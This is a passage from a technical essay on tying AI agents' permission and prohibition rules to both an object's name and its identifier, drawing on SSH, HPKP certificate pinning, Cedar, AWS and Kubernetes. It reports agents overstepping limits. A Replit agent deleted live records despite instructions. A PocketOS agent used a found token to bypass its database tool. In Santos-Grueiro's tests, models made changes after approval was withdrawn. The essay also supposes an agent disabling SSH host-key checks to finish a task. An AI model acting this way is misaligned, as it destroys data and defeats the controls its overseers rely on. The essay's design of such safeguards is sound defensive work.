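Much of the procedure would work for an agent with a rule about prod-orders. When an enforcement layer first receives the rule, it could record the database's name and its identifier, db-7f3a, without needing a central register. Before each action, it could compare both values with the record in ordinary code and show no message if they match. If the name now belongs to a different identifier, it could block the action by default until somebody deliberately changes the record.

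The agent would have to be unable to change the record or the settings. SSH lets the user change both, by editing known_hosts or by adding "-o StrictHostKeyChecking=no" to a command, which switches off the check for that connection. An agent that writes its own shell commands can do the same, and might well do so if a refused connection keeps it from finishing its task.

A database identifier is weaker evidence than an SSH host key. An SSH server proves with a fresh signature that it holds its host key, but a database doesn't prove that it is db-7f3a. The cloud platform reports that identifier in reply to a query, and anyone can copy the characters. The platform's report is probably good enough against accidents such as a forgotten rename, because there is no reason to expect the platform to misreport which database is which. The report is weaker evidence if it reaches the agent through something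 an attacker could alter, such as a third-party tool or a text file.

An agent's mistaken first record is also less likely to be noticed than one in SSH. In SSH, an attacker's key eventually conflicts with the real server's key unless the attacker keeps intercepting connections. But if someone asks an agent to protect the production database and it looks up the staging database by mistake, it will store the staging database's name and identifier. Because both belong to the same database, they will match at every later check, and no warning will appear while the production database stays unprotected.

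The largest difference is in what a failed lookup means. When SSH doesn't recognise a host name, it asks the user or refuses to connect. This suits a permission. If an agent may pay a certain supplier and can't find the payee in its records, it should not pay. But when an agent checks a prohibition and finds no matching record, it normally concludes that nothing forbids the action.

An enforcement layer that looked up objects only by name, as SSH looks up host keys, would let the agent delete prod-orders once somebody had renamed it. To prevent this, the layer would also have to search its records by identifier, as the OpenSSH client does for revoked keys.

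## How certificate pinning ties a website or app server to a key

SSH users have to decide whether to trust the key each server presents the first time they connect. This wouldn't work for the web, where people visit unfamiliar sites every day and have nobody to ask whether a key is genuine. Browsers instead rely on certificate authorities, organisations that certify which public key belongs to which domain name. With certificate pinning, a program also stores a key for a site and checks the site against it.

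### What a certificate authority vouches for

Like the administrator of an SSH server, the owner of example.com generates a key pair. The owner then asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. It then signs a certificate, a short document that binds the public key to example.com until a given date.

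Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities that their makers trust. Each authority has a root key, which usually signs certificates for intermediate keys, and an intermediate key signs the website's certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks this chain of signatures from the site's certificate up to a root on its list. It also checks that the site holds the private key that matches its certificate.

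A first visit to a website is safer than a first SSH connection, because an impostor needs a valid certificate for the site's name. But any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any name. Even if a bank buys its certificates from the most careful authority, an attacker can impersonate the bank by deceiving or breaking into the least careful one. Keeler (2019), writing for Mozilla in *intent to unship*, pointed out that having many authorities to choose from helps site owners but also gives attackers more targets.

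In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree*, they could issue certificates for any website. APNIC's *Mission accomplished?* (2017) cites the case as proof that man-in-the-middle attacks were a real risk, and describes the security features engineers later added to the web. Google had already built the keys for its own sites into its browser, Chrome. Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017) credits these pins with helping users find the DigiNotar attack. They also helped expose a certificate that another authority, TURKTRUST, had issued by mistake in 2012.

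### Where the pins come from

Pins built into a browser protect people even on their first visit to a site. But the browser's maker has to add each site, and sites have to tell the maker before they change keys. Adam Langley of Google invited operators of large, high-security sites to ask for inclusion, though Entrust notes that this approach could not scale to the whole web.

Developers can also build pins into a mobile app. An app mostly connects to its own company's servers, so the company controls both ends and can choose the pins before anyone installs the app. To change the pins later, the company usually has to release a new version and wait for people to install it.

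HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let a site send its own pins to visiting browsers without asking the browser's maker. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015), the standard that defined it, describes HPKP as a form of trust on first use. On the first visit, the browser accepted the site's certificate in the usual way and stored the pins that came with the page. On later visits, it compared those pins with the site's keys.

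### How HPKP worked

A site sent its pins in a header, a line of text that accompanies a web page and that visitors don't normally see. A site that wanted browsers to keep two pins for 30 days would send a header of this form, with a real hash in place of each description:

```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=2592000;
    pin-sha256="<hash of first key>";
    pin-sha256="<hash of second key>"
```

Each pin is a SHA-256 hash of a public key and its algorithm identifier. Evans and colleagues chose to hash the key rather than the whole certificate so that an operator could renew an expiring certificate with the same key without breaking the pin.

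The max-age field set how many seconds the browser should keep the pins, and each new visit restarted the count. A short period did little to protect people who visited rarely, but a long one prolonged the effects of any mistake. Evans and colleagues thought a ceiling of about 60 days might balance the two. The optional includeSubDomains field extended the pins to every subdomain, and another optional field, report-uri, gave an address where browsers should report failures.

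The browser hashes each key in the certificate chain it has just verified and continues only if at least one hash matches a stored pin. It must ignore any certificates the server sent that aren't part of that chain. Otherwise an attacker could pass the test by attaching a copy of the real site's certificate, which is public.

Before storing a set of pins, the browser applied this test and also checked that P contained a pin that was not in C. This backup pin was meant to belong to a spare key that the operator kept offline in case the first was lost or stolen. The browser could not check whether the operator actually had the spare key.

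A site could pin an authority's intermediate or root key instead of its own, which made mistakes less serious but gave weaker protection. Suppose a site uses key A, has a spare key B, and gets its certificates from an authority whose intermediate key is I. The table shows what a browser does with two possible sets of pins.

| What the browser receives | Pins for A and B | Pins for I and B |
|---|---|---|
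| Key A, certified through I | Connects | Connects |
| Spare key B, certified by another authority | Connects | Connects |
| Attacker's key, certified by another authority | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attacker's key, certified through I | Refuses | Connects |
| Site's new, unpinned key, certified through I | Refuses | Connects |

The last two rows have the same results because the browser, like an SSH client, can't tell a forgery from a legitimate change. An operator who pins I has more freedom to change keys, but has to trust that authority completely. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* reports a March 2016 survey in which more than 6% of the servers using HPKP had pinned a key belonging to the certificate authority Comodo. Netcraft warned that all of them could be vulnerable if attackers broke into Comodo again.

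If none of the pinned keys appeared in the site's certificate chain, the standard required the browser to end the connection without letting the user override the failure. Browsers could make an exception for certificates that led to a root installed by the computer's owner. Some companies install such roots to inspect their employees' encrypted traffic. A second header, Public-Key-Pins-Report-Only, let an operator test a set of pins by receiving reports of failures without blocking visitors' connections.

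### How a site could shut out its own visitors

If a shop pins keys A and B for 60 days and then loses both in a disk failure, it can buy a valid certificate for a new key within minutes, and new visitors will have no trouble connecting. But the browsers of recent customers still hold the old pins and refuse to connect. The shop can't send them a correction, because the browser ends the connection before it reads any new header. These customers have to wait until 60 days after their last successful visit, so those who visited most recently wait the longest.

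Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* warned that a small mistake of this kind could effectively wipe out an online business by keeping its customers away for months. A backup key might not help even if the operator still had it. For example, certificate authorities would refuse to certify a key generated by Debian's faulty software. Evans and colleagues advised operators to have a different authority certify the backup key in advance, and to practise switching to it.

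Planned key changes were risky too. Suppose the shop starts sending a pin for a new key two weeks before it replaces the old one. Somebody who last visited three weeks before the replacement has only the old pins, so the shop's server will fail the test. Ristic (2016) warned operators that changing keys too quickly could lose them such visitors. He also thought that HPKP offered too many choices of key to pin, and that people who did not understand certificates well would either choose badly or do nothing.

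The includeSubDomains field could make access to a subdomain depend on whether a person visited the parent domain first. If example.com applied its pins to all its subdomains, and subdomain.example.com had different keys and pins of its own, a person who started at example.com could find the subdomain blocked, while someone who went to the subdomain first could reach both. The operator might test the site, see nothing wrong and not know why some visitors were complaining.

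### Hostile pins

An attacker could lock visitors out of a site on purpose, which Evans and colleagues called hostile pinning. He first had to get a valid certificate for the site's name, perhaps by deceiving a certificate authority or by having previously owned the domain. He could then answer visitors as the site and send them pins for keys that only he held. Once he could no longer answer as the site, browsers that had stored his pins would refuse the real site until the pins expired.

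A site that used HPKP had some protection, because its regular visitors' browsers would already have its genuine pins. Sites whose operators had never heard of HPKP lacked this protection, so the feature endangered people who had never chosen to use it.

Evans and colleagues limited the damage by letting browsers cap the expiry time, but even a hostile pin lasting a few weeks would be serious for a business, and the attacker could demand money for his keys. Ryan Lester, whose company Cyph used HPKP, called this "RansomPKP". He was replying to Palmer's *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (2017), which proposed removing HPKP from Chrome, partly because of the risk of hostile pinning. Palmer said he knew of no confirmed or rumoured case of it.

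### Few sites used it, and many used it wrongly

In his proposal, Palmer cited an August 2016 count by Scott Helme, who found 375 of the million most popular sites using HPKP and another 76 using the report-only version. Five months earlier, Netcraft had counted certificates across the whole web and found fewer than 4,100 with an HPKP header, or 0.09%. GitHub, where programmers share code, was the busiest site to have adopted HPKP.

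About a third of those sites had switched HPKP off by mistake, leaving fewer than 3,000 certificates with working pins. The most common error was leaving out the backup pin, with a quarter of the servers listing only one pin. Others named a hash function that does not exist, "SHA245", or wrote "ping-sha256" for "pin-sha256". Around 70 sites set pointlessly short expiry times, such as five or ten seconds. One site had browsers send reports of pinning failures to its own address, where the connection would have failed the same check. An earlier study, *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air* (2015), also found that a substantial portion of developers used pinning or a related security feature in invalid or illogical ways.

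These mistakes were harmless to visitors because the browser ignored any header it could not accept. HPKP therefore failed open when an operator wrote the rule badly, but it failed closed when the rule was well formed and the keys were wrong. Netcraft noted that browsers showed the first kind of mistake only in their developer tools, so many administrators probably believed they had protection that they did not have.

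### Removal from browsers

Palmer and Ryan Sleevi had both helped write the HPKP standard, and Sleevi defended the plan to remove it. They argued that a site could not reliably choose which keys to pin. Browsers trust different authorities and can build different chains from the same certificate, and authorities sometimes change their own keys. A set of pins that worked in one browser might therefore fail in another, or stop working later even if the site changed nothing.

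Palmer first aimed to remove HPKP in Chrome 67, due in May 2018. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* then gave version 69 as the target. According to Keeler, Chrome removed it in version 72, in January 2019. That November, Keeler announced that Firefox was disabling HPKP too, in its own version 72. Safari and Edge did not support the header. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple called it "too much of a footgun", a feature that makes it easy for people to hurt themselves.

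As an alternative, Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates they didn't request, and a browser can refuse a certificate that comes without proof of logging. An owner's mistakes with this system are usually easier to fix. Keeler pointed instead to CAA, a record in which a domain's owner lists the authorities that may issue certificates for it.

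Critics replied that neither does the same job. Authorities are supposed to obey CAA records, but an attacker who controls an authority can ignore them. The logs may reveal a forged certificate only after somebody has used it. One participant in the discussion, jbash, doubted that anyone would watch the logs on behalf of a small site. jbash also thought two years was far too short a trial, because most sites are slow to adopt new security practices and a feature like HPKP might need 10 or 15 years to catch on. Sleevi answered that the logs had already exposed several certificates that authorities should not have issued, including some issued maliciously, and that blocking connections was not the only way to protect people.

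HPKP could stop an attack that the logs would only record. But Phillip Hallam-Baker, who regretted HPKP's failure, acknowledged that most site operators worry much more about going offline than about an attacker reading their traffic. For them, a small chance of a two-month outage can easily outweigh protection against a rare forgery.

Chrome and Firefox kept the pins built into the browsers themselves. In 2019 Firefox's list still covered Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox, Tor and Mozilla's own services. These pins can go wrong too. Sleevi mentioned that Yahoo had recently updated its entries in Chrome because changes involving the certificate authorities Symantec and DigiCert might otherwise have stopped the old ones from working. But the browser's maker can send out a corrected list even when the browser refuses to connect to the site. Stachowiak gave this as the reason Safari supported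 a built-in list and not the header.

### Pinning in mobile apps

An app's developer can similarly correct a bad pin by publishing an update through the app store. This makes pinning less dangerous in an app than it was under HPKP, and there is no hostile pinning if the app accepts pins only from its own code. But some people don't install updates for months, and the app may be useless to them until they do.

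Google's documentation for Android developers advises against pinning, warning that a later change to the server, such as a move to another certificate authority, will cut off the app until the user updates it. Some developers of banking and payment apps pin anyway because they have more to lose from a forged certificate than most. A pin can also protect a customer who has been tricked into installing an attacker's root certificate. Pinning also makes the app's traffic harder to inspect, which hinders both criminals and honest security researchers.

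Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A site will then need about eight certificates a year.

An app that pins a whole certificate needs a new pin whenever the certificate is renewed, while one that pins the public key can keep its pin as long as the operator keeps the same key. Automatic renewal tools may replace the key, though. Netcraft noted in 2016 that the standard program for the free authority Let's Encrypt generated a new key pair at every renewal by default. A developer who still wants to pin can turn this off, or pin an authority's key and accept weaker protection. Either way, somebody has to remember the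 pin whenever the company changes its certificates, and the person who renews them may not know the app has one.

### Refusing without a question

An SSH user who gets a warning about a changed key can delete the old entry and connect anyway. Under HPKP, the browser refused to connect, so nobody could click through the warning out of habit and give a password to an impostor. Palmer thought this refusal was both HPKP's strength and its weakness. Every wrong pin caused an outage, even when no attacker was involved.

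It made sense not to ask visitors, because they would rarely know whether a shop had changed its keys. The shop's operator knew, but couldn't tell a browser that was already refusing to connect to the shop. An enforcement layer for an agent's actions could refuse just as firmly and avoid this problem if the rule's owner can correct the layer's record through a channel that the agent doesn't control and the refusal doesn't block.

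The harm from a mistaken refusal would also depend on the action. If the layer wrongly stops an agent from deleting an old database, the company pays to store it until somebody looks into the refusal. If it wrongly stops a payment because a supplier has a new account, the supplier may stop delivering.

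## Storing both name and identifier, and what to do when only one matches

SSH and certificate pinning decide whether a connection may go ahead, so they mostly deal with permissions. Agents also work under prohibitions, where the same match or mismatch of name and identifier has to lead to a different decision. A scheme for both kinds of rule follows fairly directly from SSH. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but nobody appears to have published a full implementation or test.

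Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, put a gate between an agent's choice of tool and its use of that tool. The gate allows the call only if the agent has resolved every object the tool needs to a concrete identifier. If several candidates remain plausible, the agent has to ask.

They compared six methods with five models on 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about "the launch". No method chose the wrong tool, but the ones that acted directly chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Methods with the gate never chose the wrong target, though they completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask. The tasks were full of easily confused objects, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. The gate also checks each request only against the current state of the system. A paired record adds a check that today's database is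 the one the user meant last month.

### The record and the comparison

A paired record for the rule about prod-orders could look like this:

```
action:        delete
rule:          prohibition
name:          prod-orders
identifier:    db-7f3a
meant:         this individual database
confirmed by:  company lawyer, 3 March 2026
```

The enforcement layer needs the first four lines for its comparison. The other two help whoever handles a mismatch, because they show whether the rule is about an individual or a role and who can explain the rule. If nobody has confirmed the binding, it may be only the agent's guess.

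Before each action, the layer would do the following.

1. Work out which object the command would act on, and get that object's current name and identifier from the platform. If the platform doesn't answer, or more than one object fits, stop.
2. Find every record for this kind of action that contains the name, the identifier or both.
3. If a prohibition matches on both, block the action. If it matches on only one, stop and ask a human.
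4. If no prohibition matches and a permission matches on both, let the action through. If a permission matches on only one, stop and ask a human.
5. If no record matches, apply the default for this kind of action.

Step 1 is hard because an object can have several aliases, such as a name and a network address. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, require their system to resolve all aliases to one authoritative identity and to refuse if it can't. Otherwise an agent allowed one free worker account could open four under different aliases.

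In step 4, a full match must take priority over a partial one. A supplier with two bank accounts would have two records, and a payment to either account would match one record fully and the other only by name. OpenSSH handles this the same way, accepting any of the keys stored for a host.

Both values also have to match the same record. Suppose an agent may pay two suppliers, Acme and Birch, and receives an invoice with Acme's name and Birch's account number. A layer that checks the name and the account number separately against the approved list will find both and let the agent pay Birch for Acme's work.

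*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same mistake with approvals and calls it evidence pooling. In its example, one approval is still valid but covers an old version of a support ticket, and another covers the current version but has been withdrawn. A program that checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current version finds both, although no valid approval covers the current version.

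### Why one match is never enough to act on

For a permission, a match is a reason to act. For a prohibition, it is a reason not to. If the agent may proceed unasked only when neither value gives a reason to stop, the decisions are:

| Name | Identifier | Permission | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Act | Block |
| Matches | Differs | Ask | Ask |
| Differs | Matches | Ask | Ask |
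| Differs | Differs | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The permission column, which requires both the name and the identifier to match, has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper recommended mechanisms that need two keys to unlock, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open them. The name and identifier are less independent than the bank's keys, since the platform reports both and a faulty reply could get both wrong. A prohibition applies if either the name or the identifier matches.

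Mistakes are hardest to notice in the bottom row. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse it, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They therefore advised designers to refuse access unless it is explicitly allowed.

With that default, an agent would need few prohibitions. But prohibitions are likely to stay, because people tend to give agents broad tasks, such as cleaning up after an upgrade, and then name a few things the agent must not touch. Listing every object the agent may delete would require much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

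### Four events under three kinds of storage

The next table applies this to the rename, rebuild, swap and copy described earlier. The permission is "you may restart prod-orders", and the agent may restart nothing else. The prohibition is "do not delete prod-orders", and the agent may delete anything else. All the records date from when the name prod-orders belonged to db-7f3a.

| Event and target | Rule | Name only | Identifier only | Both |
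|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename: orders-main, db-7f3a | Permission | Refuses | Acts | Asks |
| Rename: orders-main, db-7f3a | Prohibition | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Rebuild: prod-orders, db-c218 | Permission | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Rebuild: prod-orders, db-c218 | Prohibition | Refuses | Acts | Asks |
| Swap: prod-orders, db-91c4 | Permission | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Swap: prod-orders, db-91c4 | Prohibition | Refuses | Acts | Asks |
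| Swap: prod-orders-next, db-7f3a | Permission | Refuses | Acts | Asks |
| Swap: prod-orders-next, db-7f3a | Prohibition | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Copy: orders-restore, db-e05b | Permission | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Copy: orders-restore, db-e05b | Prohibition | Acts | Acts | Acts |

Storing only the name and storing only the identifier give opposite results in every case except the copy. Neither is more cautious overall. After a rebuild, a permission that stores only the identifier fails closed, because db-c218 isn't on record and so the agent isn't allowed to restart it. A prohibition that stores only the identifier fails open for the same reason, and the agent is allowed to delete the company's new live database.

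AWS's advice to identify users by their unique IDs is therefore safer for permissions than for prohibitions. Using the ID stopped Jane Doe from inheriting John's access. But if a policy had barred John's ID from the payroll folder during an investigation, the ban would have stopped covering him once an administrator deleted his account and recreated it with a new ID.

*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), a paper on how agents confuse the identities of records, calls treating two things as one a merge failure and treating one thing as two a split failure. A name-only record causes a merge failure after a rebuild, and a split failure when db-7f3a appears under the name orders-main.

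Whether the agent should act depends on what the rule's author meant. After the rebuild, the database the lawyer wanted to preserve is gone, so deleting db-c218 doesn't break the lawyer's rule. The operations manager's rule was about the live database, which is now db-c218. A paired record doesn't show which meaning the author intended, so the agent has to ask instead of guessing. Every rename and rebuild therefore takes some of somebody's time, even when the guess would have been correct.

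The "meant" line could make some of these questions unnecessary. If the lawyer's rule is about an individual object and the identifier matches, the layer can refuse the deletion at once and report the new name later. Letting this line cancel a prohibition is riskier, because the author may have filled it in without thinking about upgrades.

Neither the name nor the identifier reliably shows which database has a given role, such as production. If an operator renames the live database orders-main and points the shop's software at the new name, the role stays with the identifier. If a switchover gives the name to a replacement database, the role stays with the name. The layer therefore needs a person to decide, or a separate source that shows which database is in production.

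### What still passes without a question

A copy of prod-orders, such as orders-restore, matches neither the stored name nor the stored identifier, so a rule against showing the contents of prod-orders to outsiders doesn't cover it. Zhu and Wang's system partly remedies this by quarantining anything an agent acquires until a separate check has established what the new resource can do and whether the agent may use it. If the agent restored orders-restore itself, that check could also determine which rules the copy should inherit. A copy made by a colleague or a nightly backup job would not go through the quarantine.

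An object can also change while its name and identifier stay the same. Suppose an agent is allowed to wipe the test database orders-test, and developers load real customer records into it to track down a fault. Both values still match, so the agent is still allowed to wipe the database, including those records. A supplier can keep its name and bank account after criminals take control of the account. An agent forbidden to delete prod-orders could still delete every table inside it, leaving an empty database with the right name and identifier.

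Santos-Grueiro lists an OpenClaw security advisory that fits this pattern. A user approved the command "sh ./script.sh", and OpenClaw still treated it as approved after the contents of script.sh changed. A layer could catch this by storing a hash of the script and checking the script against it before each run.

This would not work for a live database, whose contents change with every sale. Even with data that changes less often, checking the whole object causes unnecessary refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval covered one exact version of a ticket. Changes to a field the agent had not read led to four refusals for one model and three for each of the other four.

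Checking the few facts that the rule depends on is more practical. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give the example of a program that, just before publishing a quiz, checks that no student has attempted it and that it isn't already public. For orders-test, the fact to check would be that the database holds no real customer records, and somebody would have to write a reliable test for that.

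An agent can also delete an object without naming it, by deleting whatever contains it. For example, deleting a Kubernetes namespace deletes the objects inside it (*KEP-5080* proposes an order for these deletions). The command mentions only the namespace, so a record for a database inside it matches on neither name nor identifier. The PocketOS agent similarly destroyed a database by deleting the volume that held it.

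To catch these cases, the layer has to list everything a command would remove and compare each item with its records. Terraform can produce such a list before it acts, but many tools can't. Some losses would not appear on any list. For example, if an agent deletes the only key to an encrypted database, the platform may still show the database as healthy.

Rules about a class of things, such as "never delete a database that holds customer data", have no single identifier to store. The rule's author can list today's databases, but the list won't cover one that a colleague creates tomorrow. Alternatively, the layer can check each target for a label such as "customer-data". Kubernetes provides labels that many objects can share. This approach covers new databases only if somebody remembers to label them. If the label is missing, the layer allows the deletion without asking anyone.

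### Why the model should not make the comparison

The simplest way to use a paired record would be to put it in the agent's instructions and tell the model to check both values before acting. Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that this would often fail. He gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. The system prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. During the task, the test environment withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

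The table shows how many agents went ahead without authority when nothing blocked them. Some agents got no signal of the change, some got a notice, and some had a tool to check whether the approval was still good. Each condition had 36 runs, but Claude Fable 5's provider refused to answer in some of them, so the figures for that model cover only the answered runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
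|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Some agents without a signal could not have known about the change. Others could have found it with their ordinary reading tools, but in those cases every model still went ahead more than half the time. The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, so they seem to have understood the rule but failed to check whether it still allowed the action. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the status tool, it did check in 34 of 36 runs. The tasks were synthetic, and each model did each one only once per condition.

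Santos-Grueiro also ran the tasks with a service that checked the authorization itself before making the change, and no unauthorized change went through. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. That guarantee is also the reason to compare names and identifiers in code. Both are strings, and a program compares strings the same way every time.

The UT Austin slides make a similar point about a July 2025 incident. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The instructions were only words, and there was no program to check the agent's command and reject it before it reached the database.

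A check in code works only if every command passes through it, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file and sent its command straight to Railway, so a check on its official database tool would not have stopped it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls on a separate machine, concedes that an attacker who fully controls the agent's runtime can bypass such checks. Zhu and Wang keep the real credentials away from the agent and give it only a reference that it can use through their broker, so it has no token to bypass the check with.

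An agent can continue working after a refusal. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed a software bug and then tried to publish the fix to production, but the test environment had withdrawn their approval without telling them, and the service rejected the attempt. In 11 of 12 runs with the three stronger models, the agent then published to a staging area it was still allowed to use. Its instructions had named this fallback, so the result may not carry over to agents that have to find their own.

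### The gap between the check and the action

A correct comparison can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that many defences for agents assume nothing changes between one tool call and the next. Changes can also happen within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where a web page changes after an agent chooses a button but before the click arrives.

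Names make the problem worse because a name can come to refer to a different object. MITRE's *CWE-386*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that keep relying on a name despite this. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete the database orders-test, whose identifier is db-2b60. The layer looks up the name, finds that both the name and identifier match, and approves the deletion. A second later, an operator's script gives the name orders-test to db-64aa, which holds records for the auditors. The agent's command, "delete orders-test", then reaches the platform and deletes db-64aa.

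If the command had contained db-2b60, the identifier the layer had just checked, the platform would have deleted that database or reported that it no longer existed, and the auditors' records would have been safe. The layer should therefore put the checked identifier into the command so that neither the agent nor the platform looks up the name again.

In one of the 17 security advisories Santos-Grueiro collected, Claude Code had approval to run a plugin at one pinned commit, an exact version of its code, but ran the newest code on a branch of the same name. Nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, and in the other five, something changed between approval and action. The developers have fixed all 17 faults. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is poor evidence of how common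 such faults are across agents.

Sending only the identifier still leaves a smaller gap. If the operator had put db-2b60 into production under the name orders-main during that second, the platform would have deleted a live database. To prevent this, the platform has to compare both the name and the identifier in the same atomic operation as the deletion.

Kubernetes offers something similar for deletions. A delete request identifies an object by name, and according to Kubernetes' *delete options*, it can also include the expected UID. If the UID doesn't match, the server refuses the request and returns a conflict error. A copy of the Kubernetes source code hosted by NetApp shows that the server compares the UIDs twice, once early to save work and again at deletion. The error message gives a rebuild as a possible cause, stating that the object "might have been deleted and then recreated".

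Programs don't always use this option. Percona's *Stale deletionTimestamp information leads to undesired statefulset and PVC deletion* reports that software for running MongoDB databases on Kubernetes could act on outdated information and delete objects it should have kept. The proposed patch compares UIDs before each deletion, but then appears to send the delete request without the UID. An object could still be replaced between the check and the deletion, although the time in which this can happen is much shorter.

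Some programs check only once and rely on the result from then on. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "checked once, trusted forever" and gives the example of a plugin whose signature the program checks at installation but not on later uses. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of a check. With a paired record, the agent should therefore look up the target before every action, even if it used the same database a minute ago.

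Santos-Grueiro's general answer is commit-time authorization. When a service makes a change permanent, it must hold one complete and current justification for that exact change. He tested this with two separate services, one holding the approval and the other a ticket the agent was to update. The table shows what happened when the approval was withdrawn before or after the last check.

| Check | Withdrawn before the check | Withdrawn after it |
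|---|---|---|
| None | Change went through | Change went through |
| Ticket version only, during the write | Change went through | Change went through |
| Approval and ticket, shortly before the write | Refused | Change went through |
| Reservation used up during the write | Refused | Refused |

A reservation is a short-lived permit for one exact change. The approval service issues it, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write, so nobody can use it twice. A reservation can outlast the approval if somebody withdraws the approval just after the service issues the reservation, which is a reason to make reservations expire quickly. Zhu and Wang also use single-use permits that their system checks again as the action takes effect.

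A company that rents its databases usually can't add such a step to the cloud provider's software. If the delete command accepts an identifier, the layer can still send the one it has just checked. If the command accepts only a name, the layer can only check the identifier immediately before sending the command. This is probably enough to prevent ordinary accidents, because an operator is unlikely to rename a database in the fraction of a second between the check and the deletion.

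Once the layer asks a human, however, the gap can grow to hours. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until somebody approves it, but Santos-Grueiro found that it then carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed. In his tests, 28 unauthorized changes went through this way, and a check at execution refused all 28 in matching runs.

The UT Austin slides recommend that an approval cover one exact action, expire after 15 minutes and work only once. The program should check the conditions again before it acts and never treat an operator's absence as approval. When a human rules on a mismatch, their answer therefore covers only the name and identifier they saw. If a manager approves deleting prod-orders-old1 (db-7f3a), and another upgrade moves that name to a different database before the layer acts, the layer has to stop and ask again.

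## How cloud and software platforms store the target of a rule

Objects on cloud platforms also get renamed and rebuilt, and some platforms already store rules in ways that resemble a paired record. Cedar compares identifiers and keeps names only as notes for human readers. AWS converts some names into identifiers and leaves others unchanged. GitHub joins the name and identifier into one string, and Kubernetes keeps them in separate fields. In all of these designs, when only one value matches, the action either goes ahead or fails without a person being asked.

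### Cedar keeps the name in a comment

Cedar is an open-source language for access policies, which Amazon developed. A Cedar rule about prod-orders could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == User::"u-40c9",       // alice
    action == Action::"restart",
    resource == Database::"db-7f3a"    // prod-orders
);
```

Cedar ignores anything that follows two slashes on a line, so names written there have no effect on the decision. Cedar's *Security requirement* requires policies to use only identifiers that are unique, normalized, immutable and non-recyclable. Its example is a policy that identifies a group of employees by name. If somebody renamed the group, the policy would stop matching it and, like the old policies for j.doe, would apply to the next holder of the old name.

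Cedar can't enforce this rule, because "jane" and a long random string are both just text to the language. Cedar's guide uses names like "jane" to keep its examples readable, but warns against doing so in a real system. The advice covers the objects people act on as well as the people.

Nothing checks the comments either. If somebody renames prod-orders, the comment becomes out of date, which is a small nuisance. It is worse if the author pastes the wrong identifier beside the right name, because a reviewer will probably read the name and approve the rule, and Cedar will then apply it to a different database.

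Cedar can compare names too, if the application supplies each object's current name as an attribute. A prohibition that applies when either value matches could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when {
    resource == Database::"db-7f3a" ||
    resource.name == "prod-orders"
};
```

Testing the name goes against Cedar's advice, but here a reused name can only block a deletion, not grant access. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so it would block the deletion of a renamed or rebuilt database. To ask a human instead, the surrounding program would have to check which of the two tests matched.

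### AWS stores an identifier and displays a name

In AWS, a role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily to get its permissions. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. Frichette, in *Why Recreating an IAM Role Doesn't Restore Trust*, uses two roles called Bobby and Megan. Bobby's trust policy allows Megan to take on the Bobby role. The administrator enters Megan's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), an address that contains the role's name, and AWS converts it to a unique ID when saving the policy:

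```
Entered:  "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/Megan"
Stored:   "AWS": "AROAABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQ"
```

Administrators rarely see the second line, because AWS looks up the ID and displays the ARN when they open the policy. If somebody deletes the Megan role, the lookup fails and the ID appears instead. Creating a new Megan role doesn't repair the policy, because the new role has a different ID. An administrator has to enter the ARN again so that AWS stores the new ID. Storing the ID keeps people from gaining access by deleting a trusted role and creating their own under the same name.

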